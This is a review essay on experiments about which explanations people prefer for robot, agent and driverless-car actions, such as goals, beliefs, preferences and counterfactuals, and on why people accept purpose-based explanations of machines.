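Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, asked 19 children and 19 adults to choose between goals and beliefs as explanations of a robot's actions. The children, aged 8 to 11, were at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, and the adults were parents. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy, and explained each with a belief and with a goal. Participants picked the explanation that better helped them understand the action. For example, the robot had told the boy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. The belief was that he did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with such episodes.

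The median adult chose the goal for seven of the nine actions and the median child for six, both significantly more than half. The difference between adults and children was only just significant (p = .042). To explain it, Kaptein and colleagues suggest that adults like to know the objective when someone is teaching them, or that children were keener to see things from the robot's point of view. Neither explanation has much support yet, because the gap was only one action in nine and participants answered in small groups.

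Kaptein and colleagues also mention earlier experiments on fire-fighting and cooking, in which people who knew the subject preferred goal-based explanations and laypeople preferred belief-based ones. Families living with diabetes know the subject well and could probably work out that Jimmy needed sugar, so the missing information was the robot's reason for saying so.

Participants in that experiment had to choose one, so it couldn't show whether people would like both. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) tested this with 468 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, such as preparing a meal, with one explanation per action. Seven explanations gave a belief ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), seven gave a goal, seven gave both and seven only restated the action.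 Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, from 1 to 7, so each kind could total between 7 and 49.

| Explanation | Median total | Per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restatement | 20 | 2.9 |

Explanations that combined a belief and a goal came first, or joint first, for 64% of participants. Explanations that gave only a belief or only a goal did not differ significantly, as Kopecka and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. The combined explanations had the advantage of being longer and containing more information, but the size of the gap is still useful to a designer. Adding the missing belief or goal raised ratings by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale, whereas giving any reason at all raised them by more than two points.

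Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for restatements from their other three scores, to correct for people who like any explanation. After this change, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. But subtracting the same number from a person's belief and goal scores can't change which is higher. The new result probably comes from the test comparing three scores instead of four, rather than from a previously hidden preference.

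### Personal characteristics

The same survey measured seven characteristics, including how rational and autonomous people thought the robot was, how they felt about it, and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. Few of these were linked to a preference for one kind of explanation over another. People who liked the robot rated everything higher, including the restatements. Those who thought it more rational gave higher ratings to every explanation that included a reason.

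Each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with ratings about half a point higher for belief explanations and for combined explanations, but with no significant change for goal explanations. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that a programmer can simply give a robot a goal, while forming beliefs about its surroundings looks like a sign of independence. That may be right, but half a point is very little on a scale from 7 to 49. People who tend to look for causes in both a person and their situation rated combined explanations slightly higher. Enjoying hard thinking had no detectable effect on ratings.

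People who were anxious about the robot seemed to welcome reasons less, at least in the adjusted scores, which Kopecka and colleagues calculated by subtracting ratings of restatements from ratings of reasons. Most of that difference arose because anxious people rated the restatements somewhat higher. They rated the reasons hardly lower than anyone else did. A designer would therefore learn more by asking what a user already knows than by giving her a personality questionnaire.

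### When a robot does something surprising

A user asks a kitchen robot to load some cups into the dishwasher. The robot is standing near the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described six situations of this sort to 33 students and academics, most of whom answered questions about only some of them. Participants rated how surprised they were, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible ones from 1 to 5:

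| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant next action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Stating only the goal did barely better than a restatement. The goals in this experiment and the diabetes experiment were not comparable, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. Jimmy's robot gave the immediate purpose of one piece of advice, while the kitchen robot gave the purpose of the whole job. The user had just assigned that job, so "I want to load the dishwasher" didn't help her, and it would have been equally true if the robot had picked up the cups first. She needed to know that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding things.

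People were also more likely to want an explanation when they were more surprised. With each extra point on the five-point surprise scale, the odds of wanting one rose by a factor of 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Taken at face value, the regression gives a probability of about 42% for someone who was not at all surprised, 71% for someone one point higher and 89% for someone at the middle of the scale. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the confidence interval suggests, because the analysis apparently treated 120 answers from only 33 people as independent.

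Wang and colleagues used this finding to build a simple trigger for explanations. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and then adds it to the list, so that the user does not hear the same explanation every day.

Surprise may also change how much detail people want. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants who saw a robot do something unexpected preferred detailed explanations that helped them follow its reasoning, because they were trying to work out where their own expectation had gone wrong. When a robot had failed, people instead wanted to know how to fix it.

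### Naming the rejected option

People seldom expect a robot to mention the options it rejected. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a machine with a gripper to a close copy of a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect from that robot for ten chores, which produced 1,800 explanations. Most mentioned something the robot had perceived ("The fridge was empty"), wanted ("To keep the plant healthy") or knew. Few mentioned a choice between alternatives, such as drying the washing on a line instead of in the tumble dryer to save money.

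But when the agent has done something unexpected, a stated preference can be the most popular part of an explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. Its user normally walks or cycles home, and SAM has just bought her a bus ticket without being asked. Participants ranked five explanations, each with a different mixture of these elements:

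- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, and money was.
- **Preference:** the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Goal:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.
- **Link:** SAM needed to buy a ticket so that the user could go by bus.

People's favourite explanation stated the agent's beliefs and preference, but not its goal or the link. Including the preference multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including the goal by 1.7, but the difference between these two was not significant. Including the link reduced the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained it, so people may have disliked the length instead.

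The elevenfold increase may owe more to the details of the example than to a general liking for explanations that state preferences. The missing bicycle explains why the user couldn't cycle, and the money explains why she could take the bus, but only the preference explains why she shouldn't walk as usual. The preference also contained two new pieces of information, about journey times and about what SAM took the user to want. If it had been raining too hard to walk, a belief about the weather might have worked just as well.

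Chores like filling a fridge have no obvious alternative, which is probably why hardly anyone in the robot survey thought of mentioning one.

### Contrastive answers against full ones

Winikoff tested whether people like the shorter answers his program produces. He collected 161 responses online and analysed 104, excluding people who failed attention checks or whose answers about trust were inconsistent. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations of each action side by side and said which they preferred.

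| Action | Contrastive answer | Notable additions in the full answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | It wants to make pancakes and has not collected everything yet | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | It wants to make the mix, and pancakes | Contrastive |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | The first side is ready | Full |
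| Drone heads for a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery is low | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holding undelivered supplies | Its battery is not low | No clear preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | The supplies are undelivered | Opinion split |

The pattern makes sense given the foils. For the pancake, the program answered "why use a spatula instead of tossing it?", when most people would have wondered, if anything, why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff gives this explanation for the pancake, and it seems to fit the drone as well. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer and then flew off to recharge, so people would naturally ask why it left. The program instead explained why the drone was travelling to the station and not already charging, and left out the low battery.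 A contrastive answer to the wrong question can therefore be worse than a long list that includes the right fact.

The results for trust were more favourable to contrastive answers. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones (p = .009), and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17 respectively (p = .042). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations in any scenario, nor in whether they found the level of detail about right. Contrastive answers raised people's sense of understanding in one of the six scenarios and their confidence that the system had acted correctly in two.

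The contrastive answers were also much shorter than the full ones, so these results don't show that the contrast itself raised trust. A short answer chosen in some other way might have done as well. All six contrastive answers contained only beliefs, the six full answers contained beliefs and goals, and none of the twelve mentioned a preference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people want to hear how an agent weighed its options. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full answer mentioned a task to guide the responder. Readers who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less.

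People who received no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received a full one. The difference was significant for the flipped pancake and the recharging drone. In both scenarios, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one when they saw the two together. So people can prefer one explanation to another and still be less confident in the system than if they had received none. Trust was also slightly higher without an explanation than with a full one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

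Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. They may also make people look for problems in actions they would otherwise have accepted, such as flipping a pancake with a spatula. Similarly, Kaptein reports in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that children sometimes followed a robot's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. Neither result means that users are better off without explanations, since an explanation is useful if it makes people doubt a mistaken machine. However, Winikoff's two systems were behaving properly, so the doubt was unwarranted in his study.

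### Finding a purpose by simulating alternatives

Most driverless cars don't have a simple tree of goals to read. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA, a program that finds the reasons for a car's decision by simulating what else could have happened. Its explanations can be teleological or mechanistic, though the calculation behind them is counterfactual.

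In one test, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA works out why in three steps:

1. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, using a model of how the vehicles might behave. The car changes lanes in some of them but not in others.
3. It looks for what distinguishes the simulations with a lane change from those without.

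To find a purpose, CEMA compares the outcomes that the car's planning software tries to improve, such as journey time, smoothness and avoiding collisions. For each outcome r, it calculates:

average r with the lane change − average r without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car takes 20 seconds to reach its destination if it changes lanes and 26 if it doesn't. If no other outcome differs as much, the explanation is that changing lanes gets the car there sooner. Outcomes are measured in different units, so which difference counts as largest depends partly on how the designers scale them.

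To find a mechanism, CEMA rewinds further, so that earlier events can vary too. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts from the vehicles' behaviour whether the car will change lanes, and selects the behaviour with the largest weights as the cause, which in this scene was the other vehicle slowing down. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers added lanes and raised the number of vehicles to 20.

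A passenger can get these explanations from CEMA one at a time. If the passenger asks why the vehicle will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will decrease the time to the goal. The passenger can then ask why that is faster, and CEMA answers that the other vehicle will be slower. If the passenger also asks what would have happened otherwise, CEMA gives a counterfactual. It finds all three explanations by simulating alternatives, so a program's method of finding an explanation need not determine which kind people hear.

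Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA's explanations on 200 people in the United States. For each of four scenes, participants rated ten explanations from a pool of 30, which contained five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated ones written by other volunteers. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference. When participants did not know which explanations were CEMA's, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference. This is a good result for a program that fills in simple sentences, since the human explanations were the best of several hundred.

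The effect on trust was small. Half the participants answered questions about trust before seeing any explanations, and half answered afterwards. The second group scored 0.11 points higher, but they had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the gain can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted driverless cars more, but they may have trusted the cars before reading the explanations. A nervous passenger may not share the purpose given in "It will decrease the time to the goal", even though it is clear. Several participants wrote that they wanted the cars to drive more cautiously.

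*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* describes a later system in which a language model chooses what to simulate, such as removing a vehicle or making it turn. Another language model scored the explanations, so the scores can't show whether people would find those explanations satisfying.

### When a goal is enough

Most of the disagreements between these experiments disappear if people want an explanation to tell them what distinguishes the agent's action from the one they had in mind. Suppose a driverless taxi turns off the main road onto a side road on its way to the station. "To get to the station" is enough for a pedestrian who wonders where it is going. It is useless to the passenger, who chose the destination and knows that the main road leads there too. If the main road is closed, she needs to know that. If both roads are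 open, she needs to know how the taxi compared them, for example that the side road is four minutes quicker.

The same reasoning would also explain why a goal could satisfy the families at the diabetes camp but not the people in the kitchen study, and why SAM's user needed to hear about walking. This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments varied what people knew while keeping the explanations the same. A simple test would be to tell half the participants the agent's goal in advance. If the interpretation is right, they should rate goals lower than the other participants do, and beliefs about the same.

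An agent often can't tell what its user knows or expected. The survey of 468 people suggests that by default it should give its immediate goal and the one belief that matters most, as in "I'm opening the dishwasher first so that I can load the cups, because I can't open it with my hands full." Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind, so that the agent doesn't answer questions they didn't ask.

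## Why do people accept purposes as explanations of machines?

Psychologists have proposed four main reasons why people like explanations that cite a purpose. Purposes may be what people think of first. People may hear "why?" as "what for?". They may value goals as dependable causes, which lead to the same result even when circumstances change. Or purposes may help them work out what to expect in new cases. Most of the evidence concerns rocks, plants and caves. The few relevant experiments on machines give some grounds for doubting that either of the first two is the whole explanation, but they can't distinguish between the last two.

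### A default towards purpose

Kelemen (1999) asked children whether a rock was pointy because bits of material had piled up on it or because being pointy stopped animals from sitting on it. They tended to choose the purpose. In a second study, Kelemen first told children about the physical process that forms such things, and only the fourth graders changed their preference at all.

Kelemen proposes that children first use purposes to understand what people do, then extend them to everything else, and become more selective with age and education. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, describe a rival finding by Keil. The second graders he tested preferred a purpose as the explanation for why plants are green, but a mechanism for why emeralds are green. Kelemen objected that Keil's purpose explanations used phrases such as "helps there be more",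 which suit living things but not stones.

Adults still accept false purposes as explanations, especially when they have to answer quickly. In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) gave 157 students nine sentences that wrongly explained something by its purpose, like "germs exist to cause disease". Some students had two seconds to answer, while others had to wait ten seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted 5.86 of the nine sentences on average, and even those who waited accepted 4.52, about half.

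Rottman (2017) describes an experiment by Kelemen and colleagues in which physicists, chemists, geologists and humanities professors also accepted more unscientific explanations based on purpose when they were under time pressure. Their answers to control questions did not get worse by a similar amount, so they weren't just being careless.

One explanation is that evolution made people over-sensitive to signs of purpose because this helped their ancestors avoid harm, as Varella (2018) argues in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*. His example is the "sailing" stones of Death Valley. Melting ice and light winds push them along, but they leave long, nearly straight tracks, as if they had chosen the shortest route somewhere.

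But this tendency can change. Some of Davenport and Coley's students first read a short text about where purposes are and aren't appropriate, then made up their own. The researchers expected this to make them accept more of the false purposes, but the students accepted fewer (4.66, compared with 5.55 for students who read something unrelated). Beliefs about the world also affect which purposes people accept. Lombrozo and Carey point out that Aristotle thought rocks fall to reach their natural place, which sounds absurd to most Western adults today.

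If people turn to purposes by default, a time limit should make them accept more purposes as explanations of machines, including false ones. No one seems to have tested this. The hurried participants in Trapp and colleagues' smart-building study tended to choose causal explanations, but none of the options gave a purpose.

The theory also has less to explain in the case of machines. Germs don't exist for any purpose, so it is a mistake to explain them by one. But people do build cars for a purpose, and adults accept purposes as explanations of man-made things even when they aren't rushed. A default toward purposes might explain why people *prefer* a car's purpose to an equally true cause, but it isn't needed to explain why they accept the purpose.

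### How a purpose can be a cause

A purpose seems to explain the present by the future. When the driverless car stops "to let the pedestrians cross", they haven't crossed yet. Lombrozo and Carey discuss two ways around this problem. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim treated a person's goal as shorthand for an intention, which comes before the action. Larry Wright gave a broader definition, on which a result explains a thing if two conditions hold:

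1. The thing produces the result.
2. The thing is there *because* it produces the result.

Eyes meet both of Wright's conditions without anyone having to intend it, since they produce sight and natural selection preserved them because they did so. His definition also covers behaviour that an animal learned through rewards.

Wright's definition can cover a trained machine by the same reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Suppose a car learned to stop at crossings because stops that let people cross scored well. "It stopped to let them cross" would meet the definition, even if nothing in the software represented letting people cross.

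Lombrozo and Carey tested whether ordinary people follow Wright's definition. They gave 36 Harvard students short stories, including one about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves. Her caves are now large, and tourists enjoy the echoes that large caves produce. Versions of the story differed in how the caves became large. Students judged whether each of several answers explained why the caves were large. One answer gave a purpose, "because larger caves produce audible echoes", and another gave a mechanism, "because Sally enlarged them".

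| How the caves became large | Accepted the purpose | Accepted the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sally wanted louder echoes | 86% | 100% |
| Sally saw that tourists liked large caves, but didn't know the echoes were the reason | 50% | 92% |
| Sally enlarged them by accident while making them safer | 17% | 97% |

The percentages also include similar stories about made objects, such as a satellite dish, and parts of animals, such as a cat's ears. The kind of thing in the story made no significant difference. Students' acceptance depended on whether the result had helped to bring the feature about. In the accident story, the caves echo just as well, but few students accepted the echoes as an explanation.

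Students also rated how satisfying they found the answers they had accepted, from 1 to 7. When Sally wanted the echoes, the purpose scored 5.77 and the mechanism 5.28. When she didn't know about them, the purpose dropped to 4.17 while the mechanism stayed at 5.27. Mechanisms scored highest, at 6.14, when the change was an accident, though the rise was only marginally significant. Lombrozo and Carey think the mechanism scored well there because there was no purpose to compete with it. If people judge machines in the same way, they should be most interested in mechanisms when a machine makes a mistake, such as braking for a shadow.

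The stories also show that people can accept a purpose without attributing a mind to the thing they are explaining. The purpose was Sally's, and people don't think a cave wants to echo. Someone who accepts that a car stopped to let people cross may likewise be thinking of what its engineers wanted. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly argue that a credit applicant might reasonably expect an explanation of the decision to refer to the bank's financial goals.

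Only half the students accepted the purpose in the story where Sally doesn't know about the echoes. Many trained machines resemble that story, because developers keep the version of a program that scores best, often without knowing which of its behaviours produced the score. So people might accept fewer purposes as explanations of what a driverless car does if they learned that its behaviour came from training, not from rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers could easily test this by giving people different accounts of how the same car came to stop at crossings.

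### Goals that hold when the route changes

Another possible advantage of goals is that they are *robust* causes, meaning they would have led to the same result even if circumstances had been somewhat different. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to drive home. If the usual road is closed, the driver takes another one and still gets home.

Suppose a driverless taxi can reach the station by three roads. It takes Station Road if it is open, otherwise Mill Lane, and otherwise Canal Street. Each road is closed on 20% of days, independently of the others. The taxi fails to arrive only if all three are closed, which happens on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of days. A shuttle that can only follow Station Road fails on 20% of days.

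| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The taxi reaches the station | 99.2% |
| The shuttle reaches the station | 80% |
| The taxi takes Mill Lane | 16% |
| The taxi takes Mill Lane, given that Station Road is closed | 80% |

The taxi's goal is a very robust cause of its arrival. Someone who knows the goal can predict where the taxi will end up without knowing anything about the roads. But the goal is a poor explanation of why the taxi took Mill Lane, and the closure of Station Road is a much better one. A taxi with the same goal would usually have gone another way, because it takes Mill Lane only when Station Road is closed and Mill Lane is open (probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

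This may be why the goal of loading the dishwasher got such low ratings in Wang and colleagues' kitchen-robot experiment. The goal was a robust cause of the loading, but not of the order of the steps.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest robustness as one reason their participants liked purposes. If so, people should prefer purposes when a machine could have reached the same result in several ways, and care less about them when it follows a fixed procedure, as the drink-driving app SafeLimit does. The experiment couldn't test this, because each rater saw a single clip with one course of events, and nobody watched the blue car meet a closed road and find another way.

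### Hearing "why" as "what for"

Gyevnar and colleagues use the question "Why does a pen have ink?" to show that "why" is ambiguous. One could answer that someone filled the pen or that it needs ink to write. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022) propose in *Understanding "Why"* that which explanation people prefer depends on the question they think they are answering. If they take "why" to mean "what for", they may choose a purpose because it answers that question, not because they find purposes better in general.

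Lombrozo and Gwynne asked 252 people a deliberately ambiguous question about why invented plants, animals and objects had certain features. Everyone knew both a cause and a function. In their answers, 77% gave the function and 36% gave the cause, with some giving both. This could be because "why" usually means "what for", or because people turn to purposes by default. To find out which, researchers could ask half the participants an unambiguous question, such as "What caused the plant to have speckles?" If most of them still mentioned the function, the ambiguity of "why" couldn't explain their answers.

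The driving experiment provides some indirect evidence that raters did not take "why" to mean "what for". The teleological prompt used "why" and the mechanistic one "how", but raters judged every answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did. If they had taken "why" to mean "what for", they should have preferred the answers to the teleological prompt, but they rated the two kinds equally well. The evidence is weak because many answers to the "how" prompt also mentioned a purpose.

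Writers also used phrases suggesting a purpose in over a third of their plain descriptions, though some of these phrases were ambiguous. The prompt for those descriptions didn't contain the word "why", so people apparently mention a car's purpose even without that cue.

The link between purposes and quality ratings might have been weaker if participants had been asked how well an explanation showed what made the car stop.

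### Explanations that carry over to new cases

Many students rejected the echoes when Sally didn't know about them, and Lombrozo and Carey's second experiment ruled out the possibility that the students had misunderstood the story. Three further experiments showed that people also want the process behind a purpose to follow a general, predictable pattern. People who want something often act to get it, so Sally's wish for echoes fits such a pattern. Enlarging caves for the sake of echoes without knowing about them is an odd coincidence that may never happen again.

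In their theory, "Explanation for Export", Lombrozo and Carey propose that people use explanations to pick out information that will help them predict and control things later, so a good explanation is one they can apply elsewhere.

Lombrozo and Gwynne found that functions guide what people expect in new cases, which fits this theory. In their first experiment, people who explained a feature by its function rated its other properties as more likely, by about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale, to appear in things with the same function. The corresponding difference for causes was 0.3 points, which was not significant.

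That result alone can't show that the explanations changed people's expectations, because the people who mentioned functions may already have been inclined to generalise that way. So in a second experiment, with 484 people, Lombrozo and Gwynne chose which explanation each person read. Everyone again learned both facts about the speckled plant, but some then read that it had speckles to attract butterflies, and others that it had them because of a gene.

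| Explanation people read | Would properties carry over to things with the same function? (1 to 9) | To things with the same cause? (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 6.07 | 5.57 |
| Cause | 5.69 | 5.67 |

Only the difference for things with the same function was significant. It was small, but it came from a single sentence.

Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that the difference may have arisen simply because people understood the functions better than the causes. The functions were things like hiding from predators, while the causes often involved made-up genes and compounds. The same problem would arise in explaining why a self-driving car braked. Most passengers know what it means to let someone cross, but not what it means for a planning program to score braking above driving on.

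The experiments also did not measure satisfaction. They show that functions affect generalisation, while Lombrozo and Carey's experiments show that people accept purposes more readily when the purposes fit a general pattern. Neither set of experiments directly shows that an explanation satisfies people *because* it helps with new cases. Researchers could test this by teaching people about several machines, asking which explanations they liked, and checking whether they liked explanations by purpose less for machines whose purposes kept changing.

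Lombrozo and Gwynne also found that people who generalised more from functions did not generalise less from causes, so the two ways of thinking didn't seem to compete. This fits the driving experiment, in which purposes and mechanisms tied and most explanations mixed the two.

People also copied the kind of explanation they had just read. After reading two explanations that cited causes, they cited a cause in an average of 1.00 of their next two explanations, compared with 0.68 after reading two that cited functions. It didn't clearly matter whether the examples and the new items came from the same category (living things or objects). So a car that always explains its decisions by citing causes might lead its passengers to think in terms of causes. If so, a preference for purposes that researchers measure when people first encounter the car may not last.

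### Do people explain machines as they explain people?

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed participants pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants judged how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible several types of explanation were. Their judgements of the robot and the person were very similar, but they rated the plausibility of goals and lasting traits as explanations systematically differently for the two.

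*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) studied explanations that people came up with themselves. People used the same basic kinds of explanation for robots' behavior as for humans', including reasons that implied intentions and other mental states, though they used some kinds at different rates. Both studies suggest that people have no separate way of explaining robots, but neither shows whether explanations that cite a robot's purpose satisfy people as much as those that cite a person's.

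The driving experiment came closer to testing this. Gyevnar and colleagues expected that if people don't think machines have minds, the same amount of purpose would make an explanation less satisfying for a driverless car than for a human driver, so half the writers read "self-driving car" and the other half read only "car". The ratings for quality (p = .44) and purpose (p = .40) did not differ significantly between the two groups.

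A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. Both were .02, so the data were about 50 times more likely under a model without a difference between the groups than under one with a difference. The link between purpose and quality was also much the same in both groups (a Bayes factor of .09, or about 11 to 1 against a difference).

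The experiment behind these figures varied only what the writers believed. The raters all answered questions about a "self-driving car", even when judging explanations by writers who had read only "car", so no rater thought a human was driving. The experiment therefore supports the claim that calling a car driverless doesn't change how purposeful or how good people's written explanations of it are. It can't show that people are as satisfied by a driverless car's purpose as by a human driver's, so Gyevnar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is "no penalty" for explaining a machine by its purposes.

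Even the claim about writing needs some caution, because the other writers read about a "car", not a human driver, and some may not have pictured anyone at the wheel. Writers in both groups also knew the car's destination, so they didn't have to decide whether a machine could have a goal.

A follow-up experiment could use the same clips and explanations but tell half the raters that a person was driving. If those raters liked purpose explanations more than the other half did, that would be evidence that people rate such explanations lower when they are about a machine.

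### Saying that a car wants something

Suppose a passenger says, "The car thought the road was clear." She could mean several things:

- The car has a mind and literally held this belief.
- "Thought" is shorthand for something in the software, such as a low estimate of the chance of a collision.
- She is playing along, as people do when they talk about a cartoon character's plans.
- She finds it a handy way to predict the car and has never considered whether it is true.

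Only the first meaning involves believing that the car has a mind. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require that belief, and some researchers think that holding it makes no difference to how people predict what robots will do. But if "attributing" a thought to a car means believing it has one, then people who merely talk this way aren't attributing anything. We can't tell from people's words alone whether they hold the belief, because they can say such things without believing them and can also keep such beliefs to themselves.

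Gyevnar and colleagues compare the way people talk about driverless cars with remarks like "the car doesn't want to start today" and "my laptop won't talk to the printer". They accept that people may find such language convenient without thinking machines have minds.

The type of purpose matters too. Varella brings together 13 earlier classifications and distinguishes three kinds of purpose-based thinking. The *design stance* concerns what something is for, as in "the brakes are for stopping". The *basic-goal stance* concerns what something is pursuing, as in "the car was making for the exit". The *belief stance* also allows for mistaken beliefs, as in "the car thought the road was clear". This stance makes the strongest claim about a mind. In the driving experiment, one question covered the car's "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)", so an explanation could score highly just by mentioning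 a destination.

People also don't seem to need to see a machine as autonomous to find its goals useful. Kopecka and colleagues found no significant link between how autonomous people thought a robot was and how they rated its goals.

Whether people take such language literally matters after an accident. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe a car's actions in human terms to draw attention away from its designers. Saying "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" is more likely to distract a listener who thinks the car really wanted something.

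### How messages change beliefs about a machine's mind

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked people directly about the minds of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In November 2024, they assigned 470 adults in the United States, none with specialist knowledge of AI, to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and drew on one of Dennett's stances:

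- **Machine (physical stance):** how a language model produces text.
- **Tool (design stance):** which tasks it is good for.
- **Companion (intentional stance):** how it could be a social partner with intentions of its own.

The videos otherwise had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and style. Afterwards, participants rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues used a statistical technique called factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, which they labelled cognitive, emotional and physiological.

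| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (such as remembering things) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (such as having intentions) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (such as feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings for the first two groups by about half a point. Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard, but the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings.

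The effect also appeared in August 2025, when a new sample of 604 people rated ten of the capacities. Five came from the emotional group: having thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness. These are close to what the intentional stance involves, yet they averaged only 2.14 in 2024 and 2.19 in 2025. The five cognitive capacities, which included knowing things and reasoning, averaged 5.58 in 2024 and 5.22 in 2025.

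People seem willing to say that a language model knows things but very reluctant to say that it believes anything. Since knowing something normally involves believing it, many probably use "know" in a looser sense for machines. This is some of the best evidence that people can talk about a machine in mental terms without thinking it has a mind like theirs. But the researchers didn't ask about cars, and people may think differently about a machine that moves.

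Seeing a language model as a companion did not make people trust it more. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in the model's outputs at 4.31 on average, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. Designers may therefore not gain trust by making a machine seem more like an agent.

The 2025 participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious language model. The videos had no clear effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta, about 75% of the time in every group. But half of Theta's responses contained contradictions, such as that divers could visit a sunken city but that diving there was banned. Every group agreed with these responses less often than with consistent ones, and the gap was widest among people who had watched the machine video (57% compared with 87%). Learning how the model worked may have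 made them more alert to contradictions.

Using Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's effect on cognitive ratings. These ratings averaged 5.83 among people who hadn't yet answered the questions and 5.41 among those who had. So a short message can change what people believe about a machine, but using the machine may partly undo the change.

### Which accounts the evidence on machines can separate

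Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments did not rate explanations of decisions. Researchers could combine their videos with the driving experiment. They would show people a video presenting driverless cars as machines, tools or companions, then ask them to rate explanations that cite purposes or mechanisms. The companion video should strengthen people's preference for purposes if they like them because they believe the car has a mind, but it should make little difference if purposes are only a convenient way of talking.

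Similar changes would test the other accounts:

| If people like purposes because … | Researchers could … | And purposes should become … |
|---|---|---|
| they think of them first | set a time limit | more popular |
| they hear "why" as "what for" | ask "what caused it?" | less popular |
| goals are robust causes | show the car getting around obstacles | more popular |
| purposes help with new cases | use a machine whose goals keep changing | less popular |

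Existing experiments on machines tested none of these ideas directly, but they provide some clues. If people had a general taste for purposes, or habitually heard "why" as "what for", the kitchen robot's goal should have had a clear lead over a mere restatement of its action, but it had almost none. The robot's user already knew the goal, so both ideas could survive if people tire of purposes they already know. In that case, the value of new information would partly explain why people accept purposes.

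Robustness and usefulness in new cases are both consistent with that result. The robot's goal didn't explain the order of its steps, but the fact that it can't open the door with its hands full did. A user who knows this also knows what to expect next time.

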